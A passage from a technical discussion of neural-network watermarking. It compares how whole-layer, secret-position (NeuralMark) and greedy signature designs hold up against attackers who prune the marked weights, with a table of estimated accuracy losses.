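But a signature spread evenly over one layer is still concentrated in one part of the network, so an attacker who knows which layer holds it can target a small set of weights. The marked layer held about 3% of the weights in the network that Uchida and colleagues used, and about 0.001% in the CIFAR-10 network of Lukas and colleagues.

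An owner can avoid this by spreading the signature over many layers. Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in every layer of a ResNet-18 and measured 75.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.2% for an unmarked network. If every bit draws on every layer, losing one layer removes only part of the sum behind each bit. The attacker then has to damage much of the network, so the evidence that accuracy fails before the signature applies again. Yao and colleagues report no pruning test for this version.

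Concentrating the signature within a layer creates a different risk. The next table compares three designs by estimating how much losing the marked weights would harm task performance. The estimates are based on Li, Tondi and Barni's random-pruning results for a late layer of 589,824 weights. They depend on the assumptions that weights with the same share of the squared norm matter equally to the task, and that the greedy scheme uses the largest 5% of the layer.

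| Design | Who can find the marked weights | Their share of the layer's squared norm | Estimated rise in test error if they are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole layer (Uchida) | anyone who knows the layer | 100% | unknown |
| secret positions (NeuralMark) | anyone with the key | about 6% | under 0.1 points |
| important weights (greedy) | anyone who knows the layer and the scheme | about 28% | about 0.5 points |

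An attacker without the key can't tell which 1 in 16 weights NeuralMark uses. Yao and colleagues compared the owner's selection with those from five forged signatures and found that the overlap fell towards zero as they added rounds. But if the positions leaked, an attacker could erase the signature with almost no loss of accuracy, because the layer is so large that the network barely depends on any particular 6% of its weights. The design depends on secrecy, but the owner has to share the key with whoever checks the claim.

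The greedy scheme has no secret key, so anyone can find the marked weights by ranking them. The scheme relies instead on the network needing those weights. By this estimate, that protection is weak in a large late layer, where removing them lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. It should be stronger in early layers, where pruning reduces accuracy more. Yao and colleagues tested the greedy signature only against random pruning, so their results can't confirm how much accuracy would drop if the marked weights themselves were removed.
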